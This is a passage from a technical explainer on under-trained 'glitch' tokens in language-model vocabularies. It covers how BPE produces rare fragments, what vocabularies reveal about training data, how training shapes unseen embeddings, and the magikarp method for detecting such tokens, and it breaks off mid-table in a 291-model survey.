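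"GoldMagikarp" is token number 42,202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, more than a thousand merges later. Reddit often writes a username directly after "u/", without a space, and BPE treats "Solid" and " Solid" as different strings. The gap probably arose because both forms of the name counted toward "GoldMagikarp", while only the form with a leading space counted toward " SolidGoldMagikarp".

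Ordinary English words leave fragments too. " practition" is token 17,629 and was added before " practitioners" (24,068) and " practitioner" (32,110). After those two merges, the fragment almost never appeared as a token. OpenWebText contains only 13 examples of it, mostly misspellings such as "practitioneers", forms of "practitioning" and words broken at the end of a line. The misspelling "practitionerr" becomes " practition" and "err" because the merge that forms "err" comes before the one that forms " practitioner". All three " practition" tokens are also in cl100k and o200k, so the fragment does not depend on one unusual sample.

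Fragments can be under-trained even when the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text. GPT-NeoX had only 10 failures, and the three examples Land and Bartolo print, "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", are all pieces of longer words. In an informal test of GPT-2, "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token but " volunte", a more frequent fragment, did not.

Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer needs two merges to build one, and the first can leave a two-byte fragment in the vocabulary. Building longer words leaves more fragments. Rakuten's Japanese model has an under-trained token for 稲田大学, the last four characters of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University), because the full name is also a token.

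### Entries added by hand, unused bytes and mismatched cleaning

Developers add some entries regardless of how often they occur in text. Many reserve placeholder tokens so that they or others can later train the model for a new purpose without changing the tokenizer. Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens. However, Land and Bartolo often found that special tokens they expected to be unused, such as the marker for a hidden word, had occurred in training. They suspect that code and guides about language models contain these markers as plain text.

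Added tokens can also conflict with the rest of the tokenizer. Cohere manually added over 1,400 emoji tokens to the vocabulary of its Command R models, and all of them are unreachable and clearly untrained. Three Chinese phrases in the vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese and English model from 01.AI, are also unreachable, and one of them contains Mao Zedong's name. Alibaba's additions to cl100k for its Qwen models include archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are correctly formed but never occur in normal text.

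Byte tokens cause a smaller problem. The vocabularies of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral include byte tokens that their tokenizers never produce. Some are for the 13 byte values that never occur in UTF-8, and others are for unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation marks, which already have ordinary tokens. StarCoder2 lacks a token for one byte value that UTF-8 does use, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

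Whole groups of tokens can go untrained when the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text are cleaned differently. Windows files traditionally end each line with a carriage return and a line feed, while most other systems use only the line feed. If the tokenizer's sample contains a lot of code with Windows line endings, BPE creates tokens for common endings such as ");" followed by a carriage return. If the developers then remove carriage returns from the model's training text, the model never reads these tokens, but a user who pastes in a Windows file may still produce them. Punctuation followed by a carriage return is the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's models. In GPT-2, the carriage return and the tab appear untrained, which Land and Bartolo take as a sign of such a difference in cleaning.

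Other processing errors leave recognisable strings. Yi's vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". A faulty script may have dropped the backslash from "\n", the code for a line break, and attached the "n" to the next word. In Command R, Land and Bartolo found tokens that combine the English flag with invisible characters. They traced these to open-source software that converted pictures of flags into emoji when reading Wikipedia pages. Other vocabularies may contain the same tokens if their developers used this software.

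### Vocabulary size and the number of scripts

Each additional merge joins a pair that is at most about as frequent as the previous one, so a larger vocabulary includes rarer strings. Tong and colleagues trained tokenizers on English web pages and found that, beyond roughly the first 10,000 entries, the frequency of token number *i* is approximately proportional to 1/*i*^α. For a vocabulary of 200,000 they estimated α at 2.76, which makes token 200,000 about seven times rarer than token 100,000.

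Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) used the same web pages in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. They deleted every token that occurred fewer than 256 times in the tokenizer's sample, which removed roughly 115,000 of the 200,000 entries. A single website can easily supply a few hundred occurrences, so in a vocabulary this large, one source can determine whether a string gets an entry.

Covering many scripts has a similar effect. A language that makes up 1% of the sample contributes few strings with high counts, and its less common words fall near the cut-off, alongside spam and page templates. Each count also comes from fewer independent websites. In Gemma, whose 256,000 entries cover many languages, Land and Bartolo found under-trained fragments in various scripts, German words with the long "ſ" of old printing, and several translations of "stock photos". The under-trained tokens of Llama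 2, a mainly English model with 32,000 entries, are mostly long words from other languages.

The number of failures rises only roughly with vocabulary size. Llama 2 7B failed on 20 tokens, Command R (255,029 entries) on 306 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 3,161. But Command R+, a larger model with the same vocabulary as Command R, failed on only 75, and Jamba, with twice as many entries as Llama 2, failed on 6. Land and Bartolo also tested a fixed 2% of each vocabulary, so larger vocabularies had more candidates. They conclude that, apart from size, the most important factor appears to be how closely the text sample used to train the tokenizer resembles the model's training text.

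### Inferring training data from a vocabulary

Because a vocabulary depends on counts, it also reveals something about the text it was built from. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the order of the merge rules to estimate what kinds of text a sample contained. Each merge shows that one pair was at least as frequent as every other pair available at that step, which limits the possible mixtures.

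For example, suppose that pair X occurs 10 times per million characters in English and 2 times in code, and that pair Y occurs 4 times in English and 8 times in code. If BPE merged X before Y, and *a* is the share of English in the sample, then:

10*a* + 2(1 − *a*) ≥ 4*a* + 8(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* ≥ 0.5, so at least half of the sample was English. Thousands of such inequalities narrow the range of possible proportions. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the sample for GPT-3.5's was code.

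Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the frequency of individual strings. They trained tokenizers on public datasets and fitted a line to token frequency against token ID, both on logarithmic scales. Using this method on mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with 2.14% from a count they checked by hand.

They then applied it to token 185,946 of o200k, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. As a check, they mixed such pages into The Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497. This check is weaker than it looks because The Pile is mostly English, so 0.5% of that mixture is a different quantity from 0.5% of the Chinese text.

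Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好 (a polite "hello", token 188,633). Tokens numbered so closely should have nearly equal frequencies. However, the formula they cite multiplies each frequency by the token's length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. The name therefore probably occurred about as often as the greeting, which is still remarkable.

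Tong and colleagues asked whether a tokenizer's vocabulary can show that a website was in its training sample. They took 4,133 websites from C4, a cleaned collection of English web text, and trained a tokenizer on a random half of them. They also trained 96 "shadow" tokenizers on other random selections, so they knew which sites each one had included. For each site, they looked for tokens that appeared only in shadow tokenizers trained on it, or only in those that weren't, and compared these with the first tokenizer's vocabulary.

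The method's score is the probability that it ranks a site from the sample above a site from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 and 0.771 for one of 200,000. Comparing the order of the merges scored about 0.49, no better than guessing.

Jain and colleagues explain why rare tokens, rather than common ones, indicate whether a website was in a tokenizer's training sample. In their simplified model, a string enters the vocabulary if its count in the sample reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, and a string appears 600 times on a website and 500 times in the rest of the sample. The string gets an entry only if the website was included, so finding it in the vocabulary is strong evidence of inclusion. A word that appears two million times in the rest of the sample gets an entry either way, so it provides no evidence.

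Their method measures how much of a website's text falls on rare tokens and compares this with the amount expected from shadow tokenizers trained without that website. It scored 0.875 at 200,000 entries, with 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. Its advantage is smaller when false accusations must be rare. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of outside sites, it identified 36.8% of the included sites, against 34.6% for the older method, and it did worse than that method at 80,000 to 140,000 entries. Both groups worked with English websites and assumed that the attacker can collect similar text and copy the training procedure, which is less certain for a commercial tokenizer.

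Tong and colleagues argue that a token can reveal that a company trained its models on a Reddit user's data, and they give " davidjl" as a real example. The token is good evidence about the tokenizer's sample but poor evidence about the model's training text, because a model trained on many occurrences of the name could probably have repeated it.

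## What training does to a token it rarely sees

A string that got into the vocabulary through one spam campaign or one odd file keeps its row in the embedding tables throughout training, even if the training text never contains it. At each step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text. The loss for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

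### The input embedding

If a model has separate input and output embeddings, it looks up a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the batch. Otherwise the row has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero. Only weight decay can still change it. This is a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step to stop them growing too large. For a row *w*, a learning rate η and a decay coefficient λ, a step without a gradient is:

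w ← (1 − ηλ)w

With learning rate η = 0.0001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99999. About 37% of its length is left after 100,000 steps, and about 0.7% after 500,000. A row of 768 numbers, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, starts with a length of about 0.55 and shrinks to 0.20 and 0.004 at those two points. It keeps its random direction because every entry shrinks by the same factor. The learning rate usually falls during training, which weakens the effect. If it fell linearly to zero over the 500,000 steps, about 8% of the length would remain.

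Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting value. Land and Bartolo found that developers apply decay differently. The first version of OLMo had none, while version 1.7 applies it to the embeddings, and the rows of its untrained tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the model used in that step, so the rows of unseen tokens keep norms that are small but clearly above zero. Land and Bartolo suspect that this choice affects how much a model can learn about rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic comparison in recent models.

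Anyone who knows an unseen row's starting length and the learning rates can also use its shrinkage to estimate how many steps the training took. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, uses the lengths of embeddings to draw conclusions about the training text. A commenter objected that linking short rows to unused tokens assumes separate input and output embeddings and "decoupled" decay, neither of which the post had established. Decoupled decay, the rule in the formula above, works independently of the gradient.

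### The output embedding

The model uses every output embedding in every prediction, so an unseen token does get a gradient here. If *c* is the right token, the loss is:

L = −log p_c = −s_c + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to the score sᵢ is pᵢ, the probability of token *i*. The first term adds −1 if *i* is the right token and nothing otherwise. The score is sᵢ = *h* · *uᵢ*, where *h* is the model's final vector, so the derivative of the score with respect to the row *uᵢ* is *h*. Together they give the gradient for the row:

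(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training updates the rows against the gradient, so it moves the correct token's row towards *h* and every other row away from *h*.

In the earlier example with four tokens, the model gave "hat" a probability of 70.5%, "cat" 25.9%, "hats" 3.5% and "at" 0.02%. If the right answer was "cat", the training step pulls the row for "cat" towards *h* with a weight of 0.741. It pushes the other rows away from *h* with weights of 0.705 for "hat", 0.035 for "hats" and 0.0002 for "at", which add up to 0.741 apart from rounding.

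For a token that never occurs in the training text, y is always 0, so training only pushes its row away from final vectors. These vectors are the same for every unseen token. Early in training, when the model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, the pushes also have nearly the same weights across unseen tokens. In trained models the final vectors tend to have a common component, so the pushes don't cancel out as they would if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

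Suppose the final vector is (2, 1) in half of all contexts and (2, −1) in the other half. The pushes up and down cancel, and the pushes to the left add up. Two unseen rows start at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, is −0.67. After training has moved both rows 3 units to the left, they are at (−2.7, 0.4) and (−2.9, −0.5), with a similarity of 0.95. The first row now scores −5.0 in one context and −5.8 in the other, so the model will practically never write its token. Weight decay makes the two rows still more alike, because it shrinks their random starting values while the pushes keep renewing the part they share.

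The final vector *h* also has a gradient, which moves it away from rows whose tokens are wrong. Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the model learns a constant component in its final vectors, which gives all unused tokens strongly negative scores at once. This fits McCormick's finding that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the tokens GPT-2 is most strongly biased against writing. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, relies on the same idea. It added dummy tokens that never occur in the training text, averaged their embeddings, and treated the tokens nearest to the average as potential glitch tokens.

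Some models add a bias to each token's score, so that sᵢ = *h* · *uᵢ* + *bᵢ*. The gradient for the bias is pᵢ − yᵢ, which is always positive for an unseen token, so training keeps lowering the bias. This can partly suppress the token, so the row *uᵢ* needs to move less. GPT-J and Phi-2 have such a bias.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested how much the pushes matter. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 dataset and divided its vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare tokens, with rare tokens making up 20%. The rare rows separated from the others first, and the other groups followed. When they retrained the model with the rare rows frozen at their starting values, the embeddings spread more evenly over all directions, scoring 0.739 instead of 0.293 on a scale from 0 to 1.

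They measured prediction quality with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Freezing the rare rows slightly improved perplexity for frequent tokens, from 16.58 to 16.48. For rare tokens, perplexity rose from 814 to 3,018, as one would expect, since freezing also removes the pulls from which a model learns when to write a token.

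Yu and colleagues therefore separated the parts of the gradient, always keeping the pulls and blocking some of the pushes. Perplexity for rare tokens was almost ten times higher when they kept the pushes from contexts where the right answer was a more common token than when they blocked them. In a later experiment they weakened these pushes according to how rare the token was. Perplexity for rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model was small and its rare tokens did occur in the text, but this is direct evidence that the pushes, not just a lack of examples, damage a rare token's row.

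### Step sizes under Adam

The formulas so far assume that each step is proportional to the gradient. Most language models instead use the Adam optimizer or a variant of it. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares, and changes the weight by:

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, typically 0.00000001. (Early in training Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) For an input row that never gets a gradient, *m* and *v* are both zero, so the step is zero and the calculation for weight decay still holds.

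An unseen token's output row gets small gradients because the token's probability *p* is small. In plain gradient descent, the row's steps would shrink with *p*. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so gradients of 0.001 and 0.000001 both produce steps of about η if they keep the same sign. The steps therefore stay large long after the model has learned that the token is unlikely, and shrink only when the gradients become about as small as ε. Adam also moves the row most in the entries where the final vectors usually have the same sign. This tends to strengthen the shared direction, though that direction is then no longer exactly opposite to the average *h*.

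Adam strongly affects tokens that occur only a few times. If an input row gets one gradient *g* after thousands of steps without any, then with the usual settings *m* becomes 0.1*g* and √*v* about 0.032*g*, so the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, whatever the size of *g*. As *m* fades over the following steps, the total movement reaches about 32 times the learning rate. With η = 0.0001, this changes each entry of the row by about 0.003. Weight decay removes only 0.0000002 per step from an entry of 0.02, so one occurrence can outweigh about 16,000 steps of decay. A token that occurs a handful of times can therefore end up with a very different input row from one that never occurs, even though the model has learned little about either.

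The commenter's word "decoupled" matters because an older version of weight decay adds λ*w* to the gradient before Adam processes it. Adam then scales this small number up to a step of nearly η, so an unseen entry of 0.02 shrinks almost to zero in hundreds of steps instead of the hundreds of thousands it takes with decoupled decay.

### Where the rows end up in GPT-J and GPT-2

These processes help explain why glitch tokens gathered near the centroid of the vocabulary in GPT-J but tended to be as far from it as possible in GPT2-xl, a question Rumbelow and Watkins left open in 2023.

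GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings. Weight decay should shrink the input rows of unseen tokens towards zero. The average of many rows pointing in different directions also tends to be short, so the unseen rows should lie close to it. Rumbelow and Watkins had rejected the idea that the strange tokens had unusually short embeddings. However, Land and Bartolo later tested the 2% of GPT-J's tokens with the shortest input embeddings, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the 200 that failed.

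GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the pushes also move the token's input vector, which can end up far from the others. The comparison was not designed to test this explanation, which does not account for GPT2-small, a tied model with strange tokens at both extremes.

### Tokens that can never be the top choice

A token's row can also lie where the token can never get the highest score. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that this happens when the row is inside the convex hull of the other rows. In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

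Take three tokens with the output rows A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2) and C = (−1, −2), which form a triangle. The row of a fourth token, D = (0.2, 0.4), lies inside it. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and here D = 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C. Scores are products with *h*, so the same holds for the scores:

s_D = 0.4s_A + 0.4s_B + 0.2s_C

D's score is an average of the scores of A, B and C, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only when all three are the same, which happens only at *h* = (0, 0). Even when *h* points exactly in D's direction, as at (1, 2), the scores are 2 for A, 3 for B, −5 for C and 1 for D. D's probability can therefore never reach 50%. For any *h* other than (0, 0), some other token is more probable than D, so the model will never write D at temperature 0. At higher temperatures it can still write D by chance.

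The argument fails with a bias term. For example, if D has a bias of 1 and the others have none, D has the highest score whenever *h* is close to (0, 0).

Demeter and colleagues searched for interior words in small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, trained on Wikipedia text. Their method was approximate but rarely classed a word as interior by mistake. In one model with 50 dimensions, they measured the highest probability each word got anywhere in the training text. The top 500 words on the hull averaged 44.3%, while the top 500 interior words averaged 0.004%. With 200 dimensions, the number of interior words fell from 6,155 to 2,064. In a more powerful type of model with 200 dimensions, the top interior words averaged 40.0%. The effect gets weaker as models get larger, because a point is less likely to be surrounded on all sides when there are more directions in which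 it can stick out.

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp*, the LessWrong post from February 2023, applied the idea to GPT-2 using random directions. In such an experiment, one draws many random vectors, uses each as *h*, and records which token gets the highest score. A token that wins at least once cannot be interior, but a token that never wins is not necessarily interior. If D moves to (0.55, 1), it lies slightly outside the triangle and wins for directions between about 55.4 and 57.2 degrees, or about one random direction in 200. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the winning region can be so small that no realistic number of random draws would find it.

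Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, settled the question for GPT-2 with a more systematic search. They started with the token's own row as *h*. If another token won, they reflected *h* across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If this failed, they used linear programming, which either finds a winning *h* or proves that none exists with every entry between −100 and 100.

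They found that every token can be the top choice in each of seven language models, including GPT-2. The first method was enough for all seven models and needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so nearly every token is the top choice when *h* equals its own row. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more models and got the same result.

Grivas and colleagues did find impossible tokens in 13 of 143 translation models. Most were single characters or noise, and one was "erecti", a fragment from misspellings and rare medical words. Across the models, tokens that were impossible or hard to reach were mostly rare. Chance also matters. In a group of Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their random starting values, one had 3 tokens that needed the exact method and another had 366.

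The convex hull therefore cannot explain why the smallest GPT-2 failed to copy most of the tokens on the 2023 list. For each of them, some final vector would make it the top choice, but the network also has to produce that vector. Grivas and colleagues suggest that this may make some tokens very hard, though not impossible, to output.

This may happen because the pushes move unseen rows to the side opposite the usual final vectors. A row there can stick out of the hull and still lose every time, because the model hardly ever produces a vector pointing that way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that many of GPT2-small's longest output embeddings belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, and that longer embeddings go with lower predicted probability. These findings are consistent with this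 explanation, since a row hidden inside the hull would more likely be short.

### What happens when the model reads such a token

Most of the strange behaviour starts when a rarely seen token appears in the model's input, rather than when the model has to output it. Training has either left the token's input vector near its random starting direction or, with tied embeddings, pushed it in a direction shared with other rarely seen tokens. In both cases, the vector carries little information about the token's string.

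A very short vector can still have a strong effect, because in most current models each layer first rescales the vectors it reads, dividing them by the root mean square of their entries. The formula adds a small constant, often 0.00001, to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the row from the weight-decay example would reach the first layer at 92% of the standard size after 100,000 steps of decay, and at 4% after 500,000. The same unseen token could thus act as full-strength noise in one model and almost as a gap in another. In the second case, its position would mostly fill with information from the surrounding words, which might lead to replies like "I can't hear you". These percentages are calculated, not measured in a real model.

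Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, measured what happens in later layers. In each layer, the attention part first lets each position take in information from itself and earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. The researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0, and classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. They compared these with an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens, recording the attention weights and MLP activations in every layer as the model processed the prompt.

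Attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens and more irregular for glitch tokens. In a two-dimensional projection, the MLP activations of normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered. The two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, the last part of the network. Two other models showed similar contrasts. In the example from Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

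Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that the disturbance begins small and grows as it passes through the layers. This pattern could also come from how they selected the glitch tokens. They chose tokens for which the model gave the wrong output, and the last layers determine the output, so these layers would have to differ whatever caused the failure. Comparing tokens with known training counts, regardless of whether the model could repeat them, would avoid this problem.

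Probably few of the sampled tokens are under-trained, too, since the sample is 20% of the vocabulary and Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the base version of the same model. The measurements are therefore better evidence of what happens inside the network when it fails to repeat a token than of what scarce training does.

An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. When researchers changed the MLP activations for glitch tokens to resemble those for normal tokens, five models handled about half of the glitch tokens correctly on average. The abnormal activations are therefore probably part of the cause in those cases, but the result does not show that a poorly trained embedding produced them.

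It remains unexplained why "distribute" is the substitute for " SolidGoldMagikarp". If an unseen token's embedding keeps its random starting direction, the substitute might be a word whose embedding happens to point the same way. That would fit the fact that different models produce different substitutes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without GPT-3's embeddings.

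## Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Training leaves traces in the embeddings of tokens that a model rarely sees, so anyone who can download the weights can look for these tokens without access to the training text. Land and Bartolo developed a procedure for this in 2024 and released it as a program called magikarp. Rumbelow and Watkins had needed to prompt a model with all 50,257 vocabulary entries and judge the odd answers by eye, whereas a search that uses the weights can start from a short list of suspected tokens. The method doesn't work directly on closed models such as GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

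### The procedure

1. Decode every token to text. Set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they have no readable string.
2. Encode each remaining string again. If the same token doesn't come back, it is unreachable, so set it aside too.
3. Put special tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text, on a separate list.
4. Give each remaining token a score based on its embedding. A low score means that the embedding looks like that of a token the model never saw.
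5. Take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores as candidates.
6. Insert each candidate into three prompts that contain it repeatedly and lead the model to write it once more. Record the probability that the model gives the token each time.
7. Count the token as under-trained if the highest of the three probabilities is below 1%.

Steps 1 and 2 are necessary because the prompts are ordinary text, which can't reliably deliver a partial character or an unreachable token to the model. The prompts don't rely on instruction training, so they also work with base models.

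Requiring a token to fail all three prompts makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one prompt, which had completely changed the answers in Rumbelow and Watkins's tests. Reading the probability requires only one prediction per prompt, so there is no strange output to interpret. For Llama 3 8B, which has 128,256 vocabulary entries, testing 2% of them takes about 7,700 predictions, compared with about 385,000 for all of them.

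### The two scores

If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the score is the length (norm) of the token's input embedding *eᵢ*:

aᵢ = ‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢ_d²)

This works because weight decay is usually the only thing that changes the input row of a token that never occurs in training.

Row length is an unreliable score for tied embeddings, because each row also serves as an output embedding and training updates that row at every step. In GPT-2, many rare tokens have long rows, so sorting by length would put them at the wrong end of the list.

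For tied models, Land and Bartolo use the direction of the row instead, since the pushes move the output rows of all unseen tokens in roughly the same direction. They choose a set *R* of *n* tokens that they know the model never used and average their output embeddings:

ū = (1/n) Σ_{r∈R} u_r

The score is the cosine distance between a token's output embedding and this average:

bᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖)

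The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The second score can also be computed for models with separate embeddings, but the first is simpler for those models because it needs no reference tokens.

For example, suppose a tiny model has two-dimensional embeddings, 100 tokens left after step 3, and two reserved tokens that never occurred in training. The reserved tokens' output rows are (−2.7, 0.4) and (−2.9, −0.5), as in the earlier example of two unseen rows. Their average is (−2.8, −0.05), which has a length of 2.80. The table shows both scores for four of the 100 tokens.

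| Token | Input row | Length | Output row | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | (1.5, 2.0) | 1.61 |
| bits | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | (−0.5, 1.8) | 0.75 |
| hatstand | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | (−1.6, 1.0) | 0.16 |
| xqzv | (0.003, 0.004) | 0.005 | (−2.4, 0.3) | 0.01 |

For "hatstand", the dot product of the output row with the average is (−1.6)(−2.8) + (1.0)(−0.05) = 4.43. Dividing by the two lengths, 1.89 and 2.80, gives a cosine of 0.84, so the distance is 0.16. Both scores rank the four tokens in the same order.

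If the other 96 tokens all score higher, "xqzv" and "hatstand" are the lowest 2%. Suppose the model gives "xqzv" probabilities of 0.04%, 0.2% and 0.01% on the three prompts. It counts as under-trained because its highest probability is only 0.2%. If "hatstand" gets 0.3%, 4% and 0.6%, it passes because of the 4%, despite its low probabilities on the other two prompts.

### The check on OLMo

Land and Bartolo tested the scores on version 1.7 of OLMo. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each token had occurred in training. Tokens with low counts tended to have low scores.

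Running the three prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, instead of just the 993 with the lowest scores (2%), produced 191 failures. Of these, 175 (92%) were among the 993. About 18% of those tokens failed, compared with 0.03% of the others (16 of 48,582). The choice of score made little difference, since the number of failures among the 993 was 175 or 178 across the reported comparisons.

The remaining 818 tokens on the list passed. These passes don't count against the score, because the list always contains 2% of the vocabulary, however few tokens are under-trained. The 16 failures outside the list might be well-trained tokens that the model doesn't copy, such as foreign words that it translates instead.

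When token counts aren't available, researchers sometimes use a token's number as a rough substitute, since BPE adds frequent strings first. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token numbers and counts from about 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. A correlation of −1 would mean that every later token was rarer than the one before. Many of the 141 glitch tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's extended list never occurred in that text.

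However, the substitute misses intermediate fragments such as " practition", which have fairly low token IDs but hardly ever occur as tokens. A score based on the weights can detect such a token because it depends on what happened in training, not on when BPE created the entry.

### How much of a vocabulary fails

Land and Bartolo conclude that between 0.1% and 1% of a typical vocabulary is severely under-trained. The 556 tokens that failed in Llama 3 8B are 0.43% of its vocabulary, and the 306 in Command R are 0.12%. Some models fall outside this range, with rates of about 1.2% for the smallest Gemma, 0.06% for Llama 2 7B and 0.01% for Jamba.

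"Severely" refers to the 1% threshold. Copying a string that has just appeared several times is one of the easiest tasks for a language model, so a probability below 1% means that the model can hardly use the token. The strict threshold excludes most doubtful cases, but it also excludes some tokens that cause trouble, so the count underestimates their total. The count also leaves out partial-character, unreachable and special tokens, many of which are untrained.

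The 2% limit can also hide failures, because the procedure cannot report a higher rate. In the smallest Gemma, more than 60% of the candidates failed, so there were probably more failures just beyond the cut-off. The full test on OLMo found few failures beyond the cut-off, but only 18% of OLMo's candidates had failed.

Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) report a more extreme case in *From Where Words Come*. They trained small models on program code, with tied embeddings and vocabularies of 32,768 entries. With ordinary BPE, 640 of the 646 candidates failed the magikarp test. That is 1.95% of the vocabulary, close to the highest rate the test can give, so the true rate may be much higher. With the best of their modified tokenizers, which favour strings found in many code repositories, 44 of 646 failed.

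Chizhov and colleagues also deleted entries from the ordinary tokenizer, starting with those whose embeddings looked most under-trained, and measured how compactly the smaller tokenizer encoded new code. The first 2,000 deletions, about 6% of the vocabulary, made no difference. The test is a useful check on the scores because it doesn't require prompting the model. It also suggests that far more than 2% of the entries had little use, although an entry can be useless for compression and still occur often enough in training for the model to learn it. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on 15.7 billion tokens, so their rates are weak evidence about large commercial models.

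### Choosing reference tokens

The second score depends on finding tokens that the model never used, which is easy for some models. Developers often round the size of the embedding table up to a convenient number, which leaves rows that don't belong to any token. Chizhov and colleagues used such rows for Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, reserved tokens for CodeGemma 7B, and a set of unused tokens that Land and Bartolo had documented for StarCoder2 3B.

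Developers who train their own models can add reference tokens. Chizhov and colleagues reserved three in each of their small models, and *MUTANT* describes the same approach. Chizhov and colleagues state that the embeddings of their reserved tokens do not change during training. That can't be right for tied embeddings, since the output side updates them at every step. The mistake doesn't affect the method, because it only requires that the reserved tokens go through the same process as other unseen tokens.

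For a new family of tied models, finding reference tokens can take two rounds. The user starts with a guess, such as token 0, and ranks the vocabulary with magikarp. The user then picks tokens from the ranking that are more certain to be unused, replaces the guess with these and runs the test again.

A badly chosen reference token can spoil the ranking. Suppose one of the two reference tokens in the example above was common in training, and its output row is (1.5, 2.0) instead of (−2.9, −0.5). The average of the two references becomes (−0.6, 1.2). The distance for "bits" drops to 0.02 and the distance for "xqzv" rises to 0.45, so the ordinary word looks far more suspicious than the unseen string. Such mistakes can happen because even special tokens that look unused have often occurred in training. Using more references reduces the influence of any single mistake.

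The magikarp tool can also plot tokens by two measures at once. Chizhov and colleagues combined cosine distance with straight-line distance from the reference tokens, and ranked tokens by how close both were to zero. In StarCoder2, 44% of the lowest 2% were full or partial variable and function names. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% were tokens with non-Latin characters. Their table calls all of these tokens under-trained, but for these two models and Jamba it lists candidates that had not yet been tested with prompts. Most of Jamba's candidates passed the prompts, so the percentages may not match the mix of tokens that actually fail.

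### A census of 291 models

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo tested models available in 2024. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They wanted to explain a failure that can occur when developers continue to train certain models, and suspected that extremely short input embeddings were the cause.

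The survey covered 291 readable repositories. The starting set was the 500 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in October 2026, with compressed and test versions removed and major base models and some less common designs added. The survey used only each repository's tokenizer and the parts of the weight files that hold the embeddings, so it didn't require running any models.

Their criterion was an input embedding shorter than 0.000001, whereas ordinary embeddings typically have a length of around 1. They also required the token to be reachable, which they tested by encoding its string in eight short contexts, for example between two letters or two digits, rather than only by itself. Some tokenizers add a space at the start of a text, so a piece from the middle of a word may never appear when its string is encoded alone.

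| Type of model | Repositories | With reachable near-zero tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings | 101 | 0 (0%) |
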